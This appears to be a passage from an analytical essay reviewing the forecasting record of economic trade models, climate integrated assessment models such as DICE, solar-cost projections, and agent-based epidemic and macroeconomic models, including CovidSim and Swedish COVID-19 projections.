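With the tax reform alone, the model predicted that transport prices would rise by 2.6% and food prices would fall by 2.3%. In fact, transport prices fell by 4.0% and food prices rose by 1.8%. Adding the oil and drought shocks corrected the direction of both changes. Most of the 0.94 therefore reflects the model's response to those shocks, since including the reform raised the figure only from 0.87. The modellers also chose which shocks to add after seeing what had happened. The result is still evidence that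 the model soundly represented how costs pass from one industry to another, which a tax forecast relies on, but it is less evidence about the reform's own effect.

For public finances, by contrast, the model did better with the tax reform alone. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual changes in five government accounts, and adding the shocks lowered this to 0.92. With only five accounts, the result depends mostly on one large item, indirect taxes net of subsidies. The model predicted that these would bring in an extra 3.3% of GDP, and the actual increase was 2.4%. An error of that size would matter to a finance ministry, but the model was broadly right about which accounts would change most.

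The models probably did better here than on NAFTA, where the correlations were near zero, because a new tax rate affects prices through costs that the national accounts already record, while much of the growth after NAFTA came from products that had barely been exported before.

### Better results for NAFTA

Shikher argues that economists can now predict NAFTA's effects much better. He built a model on the theory of Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, in which countries differ in how productively they make each good and in how much it costs to trade. He calibrated the model to 1989 and removed the trade barriers. Its predictions for changes in import shares had a correlation of 0.95 with the data, against 0.31 for the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model. In a preliminary draft, Fox, Shikher and Tsigas then ran GTAP on data from around 1990 and obtained a correlation of 0.90 when they set every elasticity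 to 8. If GTAP can predict NAFTA's effects this well, its correlation of zero for the later agreements needs explaining.

Part of the difference comes from what each study measured. Shikher used import shares, such as the fraction of Canada's textile imports that comes from Mexico. If Canada's textile imports from every country grow at the same rate, Mexico's share stays the same, so this measure filters out some shocks unrelated to the agreement. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl used export growth, which doesn't filter out those shocks. For US sales to Canada, the old Brown-Deardorff-Stern model scores 0.39 on their measure and 0.95 on Shikher's, though Shikher also used fewer and broader industries.

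Both of the favourable figures also exclude trade between Canada and Mexico, where Shikher's model had correlations of −0.15 and −0.57. That trade is only about 1% of the NAFTA total, so excluding it hardly affects the economic total. But it started from almost nothing, and little-traded products matter most there. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Success of a CGE Model* (Fox, 2004), also found that the model it tested did best on trade that was already substantial and had difficulty with sectors that had traded little before.

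The data on trade barriers also made a large difference. Besides tariffs, countries restrict imports with quotas, licences and product rules, which economists convert into the tariff that would have the same effect. For Mexican manufacturing, these non-tariff barriers were equivalent to a tariff of 17.7%, higher than the actual tariffs of 13.7%. Shikher replaced his own inputs with those of the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model one after another. Lowering the elasticity from about 8 to 3 shrank the predicted changes to less than a quarter of their size but reduced the correlation only from 0.95 to 0.87. Using the older estimates of non-tariff barriers reduced the correlation the most, from 0.88 to 0.74.

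So a model can fail because someone has specified the policy incorrectly. This may be one reason GTAP forecast poorly for the four later agreements, where Kehoe and colleagues modeled only the removal of tariffs. But a forecaster in 1992 could not have used Shikher's data, because the earliest estimates of non-tariff barriers in his source date from 1999 to 2001, several years after NAFTA began. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas reply that barriers had probably fallen by then, which would make the forecasts too low, and that the pattern across industries is less likely to have changed.

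### Isolating the effect of the tariffs

All of these correlations compare a predicted effect with a total change, the practice that Adão and colleagues criticize. An example with four imported products illustrates their instrumental-variable test. A government puts a new tariff on A and B, which reduces imports of each by 30%. Other shocks raise or lower imports of each product by 5%, and a model predicts that the tariff will reduce imports by only 20%. (The figures are invented, and for simplicity the effects add up.)

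| Product | New tariff? | Observed change | Predicted effect of tariff | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | −25 | −20 | −5 |
| B | Yes | −35 | −20 | −15 |
| C | No | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| D | No | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The correlation between the observed and predicted columns is 0.95, and it would be the same for a model that predicted the correct 30%. Subtracting the prediction from the observed change reveals the error. If the model is right about the tariff, the remainder contains only the other shocks, and if those shocks are unrelated to the tariff, the remainder should be the same on average for products with and without one. Here it averages −10 for A and B and 0 for C and D, so the model understates the effect by 10 points. A recession that took another 15 points off all four products would still leave a difference of 10.

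In the real test, Adão and colleagues use the full model to predict the effect on every product, because a tariff on one product also affects the prices of others. They then measure the covariance between the remainders and an instrument, a weighted combination of the tariff changes. They choose the weights so that, under suitable conditions, this covariance estimates the model's average error about welfare. Standard formulas for statistical significance do not apply because prices across the economy move together, so they derive a new one that works when there are many separate tariff changes.

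They applied the test to a 2020 model by Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues of the trade war that the United States and China began in 2018. The model calculates the effect on US welfare from import prices, export prices and tariff revenue. The test did not reject its predictions for these outcomes taken together, and the estimated error in the welfare effect was small. When Adão and colleagues gave the model different values for some key parameters, the test did reject it, so it was capable of detecting errors. It also rejected the original model for a subset of outcomes. (The US tariffs of 2025, whose welfare effect economists dispute, came too late for this test.)

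This is good evidence that a trade model can get a welfare effect about right, but forecasting NAFTA's effects in 1992 was a different task. Fajgelbaum and colleagues built their model after the tariffs took effect and estimated its elasticities from the same tariff changes that the test uses. Adão and colleagues chose their weights partly to reduce this overlap. The test also assumes that the tariffs were unrelated to other shocks, but governments may choose which industries to protect and which partners to sign agreements with based on how trade is already developing. When Scott Baier and Jeffrey Bergstrand allowed for this in a study of trade agreements, their estimate of the effect on trade became five times as large.

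A small average error can also hide larger errors that offset each other. These errors matter little when judging the trade war as a whole, but they would matter more if an optimizer could set thousands of tariffs separately.

The near-zero correlations for NAFTA may partly reflect other shocks, but they still give no reason to trust the models. Kehoe and colleagues checked one of those shocks by running the Caliendo-Parro model with all the tariff changes of the period instead of only those under NAFTA. The average correlation rose from −0.06 to −0.01.

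### Brexit

Britain's vote to leave the European Union in June 2016 lets us compare a policy's predicted effect with an estimate of its actual effect. Around the time of the referendum, academic and professional economists published forecasts of what leaving would do to GDP, using several kinds of model. On average they expected a long-run loss of about 4%. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimate that the actual loss was 4 to 6% by 2021 and 6 to 8% by 2025.

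These figures are estimates too. Bloom and colleagues compared British GDP per head with that of up to 33 similar countries, using five different weightings, and compared British firms that had depended heavily on the EU before the vote with firms that had not. The country comparison may also reflect differences in how countries fared during the pandemic, and one of its five weightings gives the United States 61% of the weight. The firm comparison avoids much of this but probably understates the loss, because firms without direct ties to the EU suffered when their customers and suppliers did. Its estimates are generally smaller, though of similar magnitude and timing.

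The forecasters got the direction right and the size roughly right over five years. But they meant their 4% as the long-run effect, and over ten years the loss was 1.5 to 2 times as large. Bloom and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to how long the process took. The forecasters had not necessarily expected Parliament to vote down the withdrawal agreement repeatedly, or a trade deal to arrive one week before the transition period ended. Meanwhile, firms put off investment, and their managers spent time preparing for rules that did not yet exist.

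## The record of integrated assessment models of climate and energy

Climate policy depends on predictions that reach decades ahead, because a power plant can run for 25 to 50 years and the carbon dioxide it emits goes on warming the planet long after it closes. Nobody can yet check what integrated assessment models (IAMs) project for 2100, but modellers built the first of them more than thirty years ago, so some early projections can now be compared with what happened.

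Cost-benefit IAMs such as DICE project world output, emissions, temperature and climate damage, so an error in them distorts how much a government does about climate change. The process-based IAMs behind IPCC scenarios project which power plants and fuels the world would use to meet a climate target, and at what price, so an error in them mainly distorts how a government tries to meet the target.

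### DICE from 1992 to 2017

Nordhaus, who created DICE, reran the model's 1992 program and compared its results with those of the 2017 version in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (2018). He then swapped in the newer components one at a time to see which had changed the results.

The 1992 version of Nordhaus's model used data from the mid-1980s, so its figures for 2015 were forecasts about thirty years ahead. It projected the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air almost exactly and overstated warming by only 0.06 °C. But it greatly underestimated economic output and population and greatly overestimated emissions, so the accurate concentration may be partly luck. Nordhaus later replaced the model's carbon cycle, the part that calculates how much CO₂ stays in the air, which raised the social cost of carbon. This suggests that the old carbon cycle removed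 CO₂ too quickly, which would have offset the excess emissions.

The audit can only compare the old projections for 2100 with the new ones, because there are no data for that year. The last column of the table shows each revision divided by Nordhaus's estimate of the projection's standard deviation. The column comes from *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, a summary of the audit by the research programme PCHES.

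| Projection for 2100 | Change from 1992 to 2017 | Change ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| World output | multiplied by 3.5 | 1.03 |
| Damage from a given amount of warming | up 60% | 0.77 |
| Warming | from 3.2 to 4.3 °C | 1.22 |
| CO₂ concentration | relatively small rise | 0.79 |
| Industrial emissions | small fall | −0.15 |

Part of the rise in output comes from a change in measurement. Modellers used to convert national incomes at market exchange rates, which understate what people in poor countries can buy, but DICE now corrects for local prices. This correction accounts for most of a 35% increase in the figure for 2015, while most of the increase for 2100 comes from assuming faster growth. Economists in the 1980s expected productivity growth to fall sharply after 2025, but later versions of DICE assume that rapid growth continues. Nordhaus says he "cobbled together" the first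 damage function from very rudimentary information. Climate damages are still hard enough to estimate that researchers have since retracted one prominent estimate.

The largest revision was to the social cost of carbon for 2015, which rose from $5 to $31 a ton. None of the revisions behind it was anywhere near sixfold, but the social cost of carbon multiplies several uncertain quantities together:

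$$\text{SCC} = \sum_t d_t \times w_t \times h_t \times Y_t$$

For each future year $t$, $w_t$ is the extra warming from one more ton of CO₂, $h_t$ is the share of output lost per degree, $Y_t$ is world output, and $d_t$ is the discount factor, or the weight on a dollar in that year. If all four quantities are too low by a factor of 1.58, the result is too low by a factor of $1.58^4$, or 6.2, which is the size of the actual revision. Almost all of the actual errors made the result too low, so they did little to cancel each other. The new carbon cycle contributed most to the increase, followed by economic changes, including those to the damage function and the welfare function that determines discounting. Only the revision to emissions per unit of output lowered the figure.

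Nordhaus replies that revisions of this size are unsurprising. Most were smaller than one standard deviation and the largest were only slightly above it, which is about what one would expect from an honest estimate of uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the model, but Nordhaus calculated the standard deviations with the 2008 and 2017 versions, so readers of the 1992 results did not have them. The revisions are also only the part of the error discovered so far, and he notes that the final error in 2100 may well be larger. The 2017 model puts the social cost of carbon between $6 and $93 with 90% probability, a range that spans very different carbon taxes and just excludes the model's own 1992 estimate.

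Comparing DICE with PAGE and FUND, the other two well-known cost-benefit models, would not have revealed the problem, because their early estimates were close to DICE's $5. The NAFTA models of 1992 had likewise agreed with one another. The IPCC and others often use the spread between models as a measure of uncertainty, but Nordhaus warns that it may dramatically understate the uncertainty. When he varied five uncertain parameters within DICE, the 90% range for warming by 2100 was 3.2 °C wide, whereas the ranges across models in comparison studies were only 0.6 to 2.1 °C wide.

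### The price of solar power

Process-based models have to project the cost of each energy technology, and they badly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of the cost of building solar power systems, reported by nine modelling teams in 2014, in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $1,000 in 2010 would have cost about $770 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $540 at 6%, but the real price was about $200.

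The modellers had not overlooked the fact that technologies get cheaper. Most of the models contained an experience curve, also called Wright's law, which relates the cost $c$ of a technology to the total amount $Q$ produced so far:

$$c = c_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $c_0$ and $Q_0$ are the cost and the total production at the start, and $b$ sets how fast costs fall. With $b = 0.32$, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%.

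This formula can cause problems when an optimizer uses it. Suppose solar power costs 100 and coal power 55, and each doubling makes solar 20% cheaper (the figures are invented). After three doublings, solar costs 51 and beats coal. Many IAMs optimize all investments for the century at once, with perfect foresight of costs, so the cheapest plan may be to complete those three doublings in a few years, faster than anyone could build the factories or find the land.

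To prevent such results, modellers added limits on how fast a technology can spread, and floor costs below which its price can never fall. In the example, with a floor of 60, solar would never become cheaper than coal, so the cheapest plan would not include even the first doubling and the projected cost would stay at 100. A limit on construction speed has a similar but milder effect, because slower construction means fewer doublings by any given date and therefore higher costs.

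The modellers had to guess the realistic limits. Cost floors and limits on deployment speed can only make a technology more expensive or scarcer, so errors in them accumulated in one direction, whereas errors in a guessed growth rate might have cancelled out across the nine teams. Real solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and modellers then set lower ones. Way and colleagues say they know of no empirical evidence for such floors, and consider excessive limits a likely and important reason for the failed projections. The modellers had added the limits to stop an optimizer from exploiting a simple cost formula, but for solar power the formula turned out to be more accurate without them.

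Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, reviews several causes besides the limits. Most models represent all climate policy as a price on carbon, but governments subsidized solar power directly. Many models used costs that were too low for nuclear power and for capturing carbon from smokestacks, and relied on those technologies instead of solar. Two major models, AIM and GCAM, have no experience curve and take future costs as an input, so their errors must have come from elsewhere.

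### How well experience curves forecast

Way and colleagues also tested the experience curve without floors or limits. Researchers had already backtested the method on 50 technologies. For each one, they picked past dates, fitted the curve to the data available at each date, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Across roughly 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. When Way and colleagues applied it to solar power, wind power and batteries, most of the later costs fell within the 95% range. Electrolysers, which make hydrogen from electricity, had a short and volatile history, and their forecasts were less accurate.

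The backtests gave the method an advantage by supplying the actual amount of each technology built in later years, which real forecasters and IAMs have to project. The advantage was probably small, since an even simpler rule does about equally well without it. This rule, a generalized form of Moore's law, assumes that costs fall by the same percentage every year, regardless of how much is built. Researchers also used Wright's law in 2010 to publish a forecast of solar costs in 2020, and it was far more accurate than any projection made at the time by IAMs or by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

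Wright's law and Moore's law forecast equally well because production of improving technologies has tended to grow at a steady rate, so time and total production rise together. But they have opposite implications for a government considering a subsidy. Under Wright's law, building more solar panels now makes later ones cheaper, whereas under Moore's law the price will fall anyway, so the government could save money by waiting. So even an excellent record of forecasting costs doesn't show what effect the subsidy would have. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of production in the Second World War which indicates that extra demand did cause prices to fall. In that study, too, the two rules predicted about equally well.

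Simple curves are much less reliable for forecasting how much solar power the world will build. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues used data up to 2015 to forecast solar's share of the world's electricity in 2023. The actual share was 5.3%. An exponential curve gave 12%, and a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, gave 1.5%. Their own model, which learns from how growth sped up and slowed down in individual countries, gave 4.8%.

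### Whether newer scenarios still underestimate solar power

Baumgärtner and Farmer checked about 570 cost projections from 13 integrated assessment models in the scenario database of the IPCC's sixth assessment report. They compared each projection with their own forecast for the same amount of installed capacity, so a scenario with little solar power was not penalized for its slower fall in costs. For solar, 85% of the projected costs were above the median forecast, but most of the gap came from outdated starting costs. Once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected these, most projections were close to their forecast. The wind projections needed no such correction.

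Their forecast for wind even includes a floor cost. Turbines have become cheaper, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to put up. If that continues, the cost of wind power would level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, whereas solar power would reach about $8 by 2050. A floor cost can be reasonable when it comes from data on the separate costs of a technology.

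Modelers still use some of the older limits. Wagenvoort found that, in AR6 scenarios, several major models cap growth in the renewable share of electricity at 1.4 percentage points a year from 2020. The actual share has grown faster than that since 2022. Many models also keep the cost of building solar power well above the 2023 world average of $500 per kilowatt.

Other recent reviews find the same problem, though it is less widespread than their headlines suggest. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* summarizes a 2025 review of 40 studies with 150 long-term scenarios. Most of them put the cost of large solar plants in 2050 at $160 to $630 per kilowatt, and the world average today is already around $500. The upper end of that range is out of date, but the lower end allows for a further fall of two-thirds. *Systematic Underestimation*, a review by the German solar research institute ISFH,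 found that about 18% of studies assumed more than €500 per kilowatt even in 2050.

It is harder to say whether the newer scenarios contain too little solar power, because forecasts of solar growth differ widely. Wagenvoort's median forecast for solar generation in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice the electricity the world generated from all sources in 2024. The median of 1,189 AR6 scenarios falls below the 10th percentile of his forecast. Jakhmola and colleagues expect solar to supply only about 21% of electricity in 2050. Compared with their forecast, AR6 scenarios without new climate policies have too little solar power, those that limit warming to 2 °C are about right, and many of those that limit it to 1.5 °C have more than is likely. The forecasts differ mainly in when solar growth slows, which no one can determine from early data.

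The evidence on costs is more consistent, but much of it comes from one group. J. Doyne Farmer of Oxford co-wrote both cost studies and supervised Wagenvoort's thesis, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

The models have improved, some more than others. Wagenvoort found that 60 to 70% of the scenarios from two models, REMIND and WITCH, were consistent with the historical growth of wind and solar power, while most other models produced mainly inconsistent ones. REMIND's modellers had revised how they represent the cost of fitting variable power sources into the grid, and solar and wind power then grew much faster in their scenarios. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), the modellers' own association, also now checks scenarios against recent history. Under the rules in its *Historical Vetting*, a scenario fails if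 it contradicts data for past years, including data on solar capacity in 2025. These checks will catch outdated starting points, the main fault that Baumgärtner and Farmer found, but they can miss a scenario that starts at the right level and then grows at the wrong rate.

### Emissions scenarios and hindcasts

Total emissions have stayed much closer to the scenarios than solar costs have. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* compares actual CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels and industry since 1990 with four generations of IPCC scenarios. In each generation, the medium scenarios matched the data quite well.

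During the 2000s, emissions ran along the upper edge of the range of scenarios, and some researchers concluded that the scenarios were too optimistic. As late as 2020, defenders of the highest scenario, RCP8.5, could still point out that it matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1%. But scenarios with the same starting point take decades to diverge, so a close match over 15 years was weak evidence about 2100. RCP8.5 assumed a huge expansion of coal, but Pielke (2025) notes in *Hits and Misses* that the IEA had substantially cut its coal projections by 2010, a year before RCP8.5 appeared in the scientific literature.

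In April 2026 the modellers dropped scenarios of this kind. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scenarios that climate scientists will use for the next IPCC report. The highest one has emissions of 3,820 billion tonnes of CO₂ between 2024 and 2100, about half as much as its predecessor, according to IntelliNews. Van Vuuren and colleagues say the old level has become implausible because of the falling cost of renewables, new climate policies and the recent trend in emissions. Warming under the new scenario could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*.

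An accurate total can hide large errors in its parts. Pielke reviews a comparison of three decades of IEA scenarios with actual outcomes. The scenarios based on current policies tracked the world's total energy demand well, but those designed to meet climate goals projected far too little solar power and too much nuclear power. Similarly, the 1992 version of DICE projected too little output and too much CO₂ per unit of output. Such errors can offset each other in a forecast of the total, but that does not help a government choosing whether to subsidize solar panels or reactors.

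A hindcast, in which modellers run a model over a past period and compare the result with the record, can expose errors in the model's parts. IAM hindcasts are fairly rare and mostly narrow. Examples include hindcasts of US energy demand from 1960 to 1990 and of transport energy in Western Europe from 1970 to 2003. Another team tested how its model of India responded to the rise in oil prices between 2003 and 2006. This comes closer to testing a causal effect because the model had to reproduce the response to a particular shock. In all these cases the modellers found discrepancies and revised their assumptions to reduce them. Such revisions improve the model, but the revised version needs a new test on other data. The European transport hindcasts also did not establish which of many combinations of parameters was right.

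Many of the large models are also poorly suited to hindcasting, because real investors lack the perfect foresight that these models assume, and real governments do not always choose the cheapest way to meet a target. If such a model fails to reproduce the 1990s, the reason may be that the world did not minimize costs then.

### The case for scenarios as explorations

Modellers have long said that they want insights, not numbers. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*. They accept that reality has diverged a long way from the projections, and argue that the mistake was to give the projections so much authority. They think a model should instead help people find explanations that they can test elsewhere. For example, if a model builds 20 to 50% more onshore wind power when the government covers part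 of the investment risk, they would report the mechanism instead of presenting that range as a prediction. The mechanism is that lower risk reduces interest rates and so makes wind farms cheaper to finance, which economists or bankers could check without running the model.

Elder and colleagues support this with a calculation. If a system has 15 independent, normally distributed quantities, there is about an even chance that at least one will end up more than two standard deviations from its expected value. With 250 quantities, there is about an even chance that at least one will be off by more than three standard deviations. An energy system has many uncertain quantities, so at least one will almost certainly turn out very differently from the central projection, as solar power did. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that real uncertainties are often correlated, which makes extreme surprises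 somewhat less likely than in this calculation.

The argument is persuasive for recessions, wars and elections, but less so for the cost of solar power. Elder and colleagues do not claim that anyone could have foreseen the fall in that cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer think people could have foreseen it by extending the historical trend, and that the few who did received little attention. The 2010 forecast supports their view.

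The purpose of exploring options does not fully excuse the solar projections either, because exploring options requires a range of scenarios wide enough to include what may happen. In an earlier comparison of scenarios that limited warming to 2 °C, reported by RenewEconomy, solar supplied about 5 to 17% of the world's electricity in 2050, and the real share passed the bottom of that range in 2023. The 2,905 cost projections came from nine teams and many different assumptions about policy, yet none of them showed solar power becoming nearly as cheap as it did.

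## The record of agent-based models of epidemics and economies

Epidemic models can be tested much sooner than climate models, because anyone can compare a projection made in April with the deaths counted by July. Agent-based models (ABMs) had their most public test in the spring of 2020, when modellers used them to advise governments on COVID-19. The record of economic ABMs has received less public attention, and much of it comes from a single family of models.

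### From contacts to a forecast

Take six people who form a chain. Ann lives with Ben, Ben works with Cem, Cem lives with Dora, Dora works with Eva, and Eva lives with Finn. Ann catches a virus. An infected person passes it to a housemate with probability 0.8 and to a colleague with probability 0.5, and then recovers. (The figures are invented.)

The computer goes through the contacts in order and draws a random number each time to decide whether the virus passes. In one run Ben infects nobody at work, and the outbreak ends with two cases. In another the virus reaches Finn. Over many runs, 60% of outbreaks stop at one or two people, 13% infect all six, and the average is 2.8 infections. With so few people, one can check the average by hand. If $h$ is the probability of infection at home and $w$ the probability at work, it is:

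$$1 + h + hw + h^2w + h^2w^2 + h^3w^2 = 2.81$$

Each term is the probability that the virus gets as far as the next person in the chain.

To predict the effect of closing workplaces, the modeller sets $w$ to zero and runs the simulation again. The average falls to 1.8, so the closure prevents 1.0 infections. But suppose that people who hear about the virus become careful at work without any order, which lowers $w$ to 0.2. The average without the closure is then 2.1, so the closure prevents only 0.3 infections. A model that leaves out this caution overstates the number of infections and overstates the effect of the closure about threefold.

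### Imperial College's March 2020 report

CovidSim, which a team at Imperial College London developed from an older model of pandemic influenza, applies the same procedure to tens of millions of simulated people. It uses census data to set their ages and households, and data on class sizes, workplaces and commuting to set whom else they meet. About a third of infections occur at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used the model to compare ways of slowing COVID-19 in Great Britain and the United States. It came out on 16 March, a week before Britain's lockdown.

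The table gives their projections for Great Britain assuming a reproduction number of 2.4, meaning each case infects 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic.

| Policy | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Best three-month package to slow the epidemic | about 250,000 |
| Isolation of cases, quarantine of their households and general distancing, as needed over two years | 85,000 to 98,000 |
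| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on how many intensive-care cases the government waits for before it acts.

The figure in the first row became famous. Ferguson and colleagues called that scenario unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour even without orders, so the actual death toll does not show that the figure was wrong, though critics have treated it as a failed forecast. The figure also depended little on the details of the simulation. If 81% of about 65 million people catch a virus that kills 0.9% of those infected, about 470,000 die.

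The last row comes closest to what Britain did, and actual deaths ran well above the model's central results for it. Report 9 did not model the lockdown that the government ordered. That lockdown was stricter than the package in the table and should have made deaths lower than projected, so the error must have come from something other than this difference in policy.

In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) attributed much of CovidSim's error to its inputs. They reran the model and found that it tracked British deaths well with a reproduction number between 3.0 and 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. They argue that the model was not at fault for lacking these values in early March. That is a fair defence of the equations, but a minister has to act on the equations and the inputs together. Rice and colleagues also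 chose the better values after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that other changes to the inputs could have fitted the data too.

CovidSim has 940 input parameters, though some, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 runs. Independent researchers later varied 19 of the most influential ones together, in 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. In the scenario for which Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths, the average result was almost twice that number, and a few runs gave five or six times that number. The standard deviation of the inputs was about 20% of their average value, while that of predicted deaths was 61% of the average in that scenario and 39% in one with looser controls.

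Small errors grow this much because infections multiply. Over thirty days, an epidemic that doubles every five days grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold. Three inputs accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation in deaths: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before cases isolate, and how much social distancing reduces contacts. Modellers could not have looked up the effect of distancing in March 2020, because no country had tried it on this scale for so long.

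Even with this variation, the model did not match actual deaths well in either scenario. The simulated epidemics began too slowly. Reporting a range around each projection would have given ministers a better idea of the uncertainty, but a range that reflects only uncertainty in the parameters can still exclude the actual outcome.

### The Swedish projections

Sweden offers a cleaner test, because its government kept to mild restrictions while most of Europe locked down. In April 2020 a team that included Peter Kasson and Lynn Kamerlin of Uppsala University adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden's 10 million residents and projected what would happen if the policy of 10 April continued. Yarmol-Matusiak, Cipriano and Stranges (2021) report the actual outcomes in *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland*.

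| | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths by early July | 96,000 (range 52,000 to 183,000) | about 5,500 |
| Peak number of intensive-care beds in use | at least 20,000 | 558 |

Uncounted COVID-19 deaths do not explain the gap. Between late March and early July, deaths from all causes exceeded the average of the previous five years by 5,388, which is almost the same as the number of recorded COVID-19 deaths. A change of policy also explains little of it, since Sweden did not impose the strict closures that its neighbours ordered.

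The main omission was voluntary caution. In the simulation, students stayed away from closed schools and universities, people over 70 reduced their contacts, most people with symptoms stayed at home, and everybody else carried on as usual. "We expected many more deaths and hospitalisations than what actually occurred," Kasson says in Uppsala University's *Voluntary measures to prevent Coronavirus infection were very effective* (2020). When the modellers added voluntary measures, the results came closer to the data. Kamerlin cites studies of people's movements indicating that at least a third of the population had reduced its exposure.

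Adding a mechanism after the event usually improves a model's fit, so the movement data are stronger evidence than the better fit. Yarmol-Matusiak and colleagues found that visits to shops and places of recreation fell by about 20% in Sweden in late March and early April, compared with 40 to 50% in the other Nordic countries. By mid-May, Swedes were staying at home about as much as their neighbours. The same paper cites an estimate that legal restrictions accounted for only about 12% of the fall in movement in the United States. A model that includes legal restrictions but not fear may therefore miss most of the change in behaviour.

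But caution after publication cannot fully explain the gap. The team also simulated a strict package from 10 April, with schools and non-essential businesses closed and 90% of people keeping their distance. In the model, this reduced deaths to about a third, or some 32,000, still almost six times the actual number. So the simulated epidemic must have been much too large by 10 April, or much too deadly.

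The calibration probably contributed to this. The modellers used two growth rates, one from European data and one from Swedish deaths between 21 March and 6 April. COVID-19 deaths typically occur about two weeks after the first symptoms, so deaths in late March reflected infections from early and mid-March, before most Swedes had changed their habits. The model could match recent deaths and still be wrong about how fast the virus was spreading.

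Nobody in the simulation became more careful as deaths mounted, and trying both growth rates did not reveal this problem. Without any measures, the virus kept spreading until few people were left to infect, so both rates led to at least 100,000 deaths by July. The published range of 52,000 to 183,000 deaths reflected uncertainty about the fatality rate but did not account for people changing their behaviour.

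The model also exaggerated what a policy could achieve. It implied that the strict package would save about 64,000 lives by July. Since about 5,500 people died in total, no policy could have saved more than that in those months, so the predicted benefit was at least eleven times too large. That error would have badly misled anyone weighing lives against the harm of closures, and an automated optimizer would have chosen restrictions far too strict for the number of lives they saved.

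The model was more accurate in ranking policies, predicting fewer deaths under stricter measures. By early July, Norway, Denmark and Finland had between 0.05 and 0.10 deaths per thousand people, compared with 0.54 in Sweden. The countries also differed in other ways, including how much they tested and how badly the virus hit their care homes, but early closures probably explain part of the gap. Kamerlin and Kasson's revised analysis, *Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures* (2020), also concluded that the Swedish approach led to more deaths than early, strict control would have.

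That analysis also gives a reason why the projection for intensive care was even further off than the one for deaths. Many Swedish patients died outside intensive care, which suggests that doctors considered patients' prospects before admitting them. The number of beds in use therefore depended partly on a medical decision that the first model left out.

Some early projections for Sweden were fairly accurate. In *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden*, a scenario with strong distancing among older people and moderate distancing among younger ones matched the data well, but the researchers chose it as the best match only after seeing the data. Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022) reviewed early prediction studies of all kinds for Sweden. Of the 12 that passed a check for bias, four had an average error below 20%.

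### Forecasts of whole economies

Economists have built agent-based models with real data since at least 1974. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) describes one that Barbara Bergmann built that year. Its simulated workers, firms, bank and government reproduced US statistics from 1967 to 1970, but the model was fitted to those years after they had ended. When the field revived about thirty years later, most models explained growth and business cycles in general terms, without much connection to data.

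In 2023, the economist Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published a full-scale model of Austria's economy. They set its starting position using national accounts, the census and tables of what industries buy from each other. Simulated firms then produce, hire and trade, and households spend. The model adds up these transactions to forecast the main macroeconomic totals and break them down by industry.

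Poledna and colleagues compared these forecasts with those of two standard models, on data not used to fit the models. One was a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. The other was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the kind that central banks use, in which households and firms plan ahead. Their abstract, as reproduced in *Agent Based Macro*, describes their model as the first ABM that "can compete" with both. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents fast software for running the model, also calls the model's short-term forecasts competitive. The ABM thus forecasts about as well as the standard models at short horizons, with no claim that it does better in general.

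The ABM was compared with models that do not forecast very well. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) notes that economists have improved the accuracy of their forecasts only modestly over decades, and that DSGE models have done no better than simple statistical benchmarks more than one quarter ahead. Still, parity was an achievement for an ABM, because a model with so many interacting parts could easily have drifted away from the data, and the VAR was built only to forecast.

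Poledna and colleagues say their model could be used to study the effects of monetary and fiscal changes. Matching other models at forecasting totals is little evidence that it would get those effects right, for the same reason that a perfect forecast of output proved nothing about the invented tax cut.

Several groups have since extended the work. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) adds housing markets and households with different incomes and wealth, calibrates the model to all 38 OECD countries, and tests it on data not used in the calibration. The Bank of Canada has a model called CANVAS, and a 2026 extension by Cars Hommes and Poledna deals with forecasting crises. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* tries to forecast with much less data.

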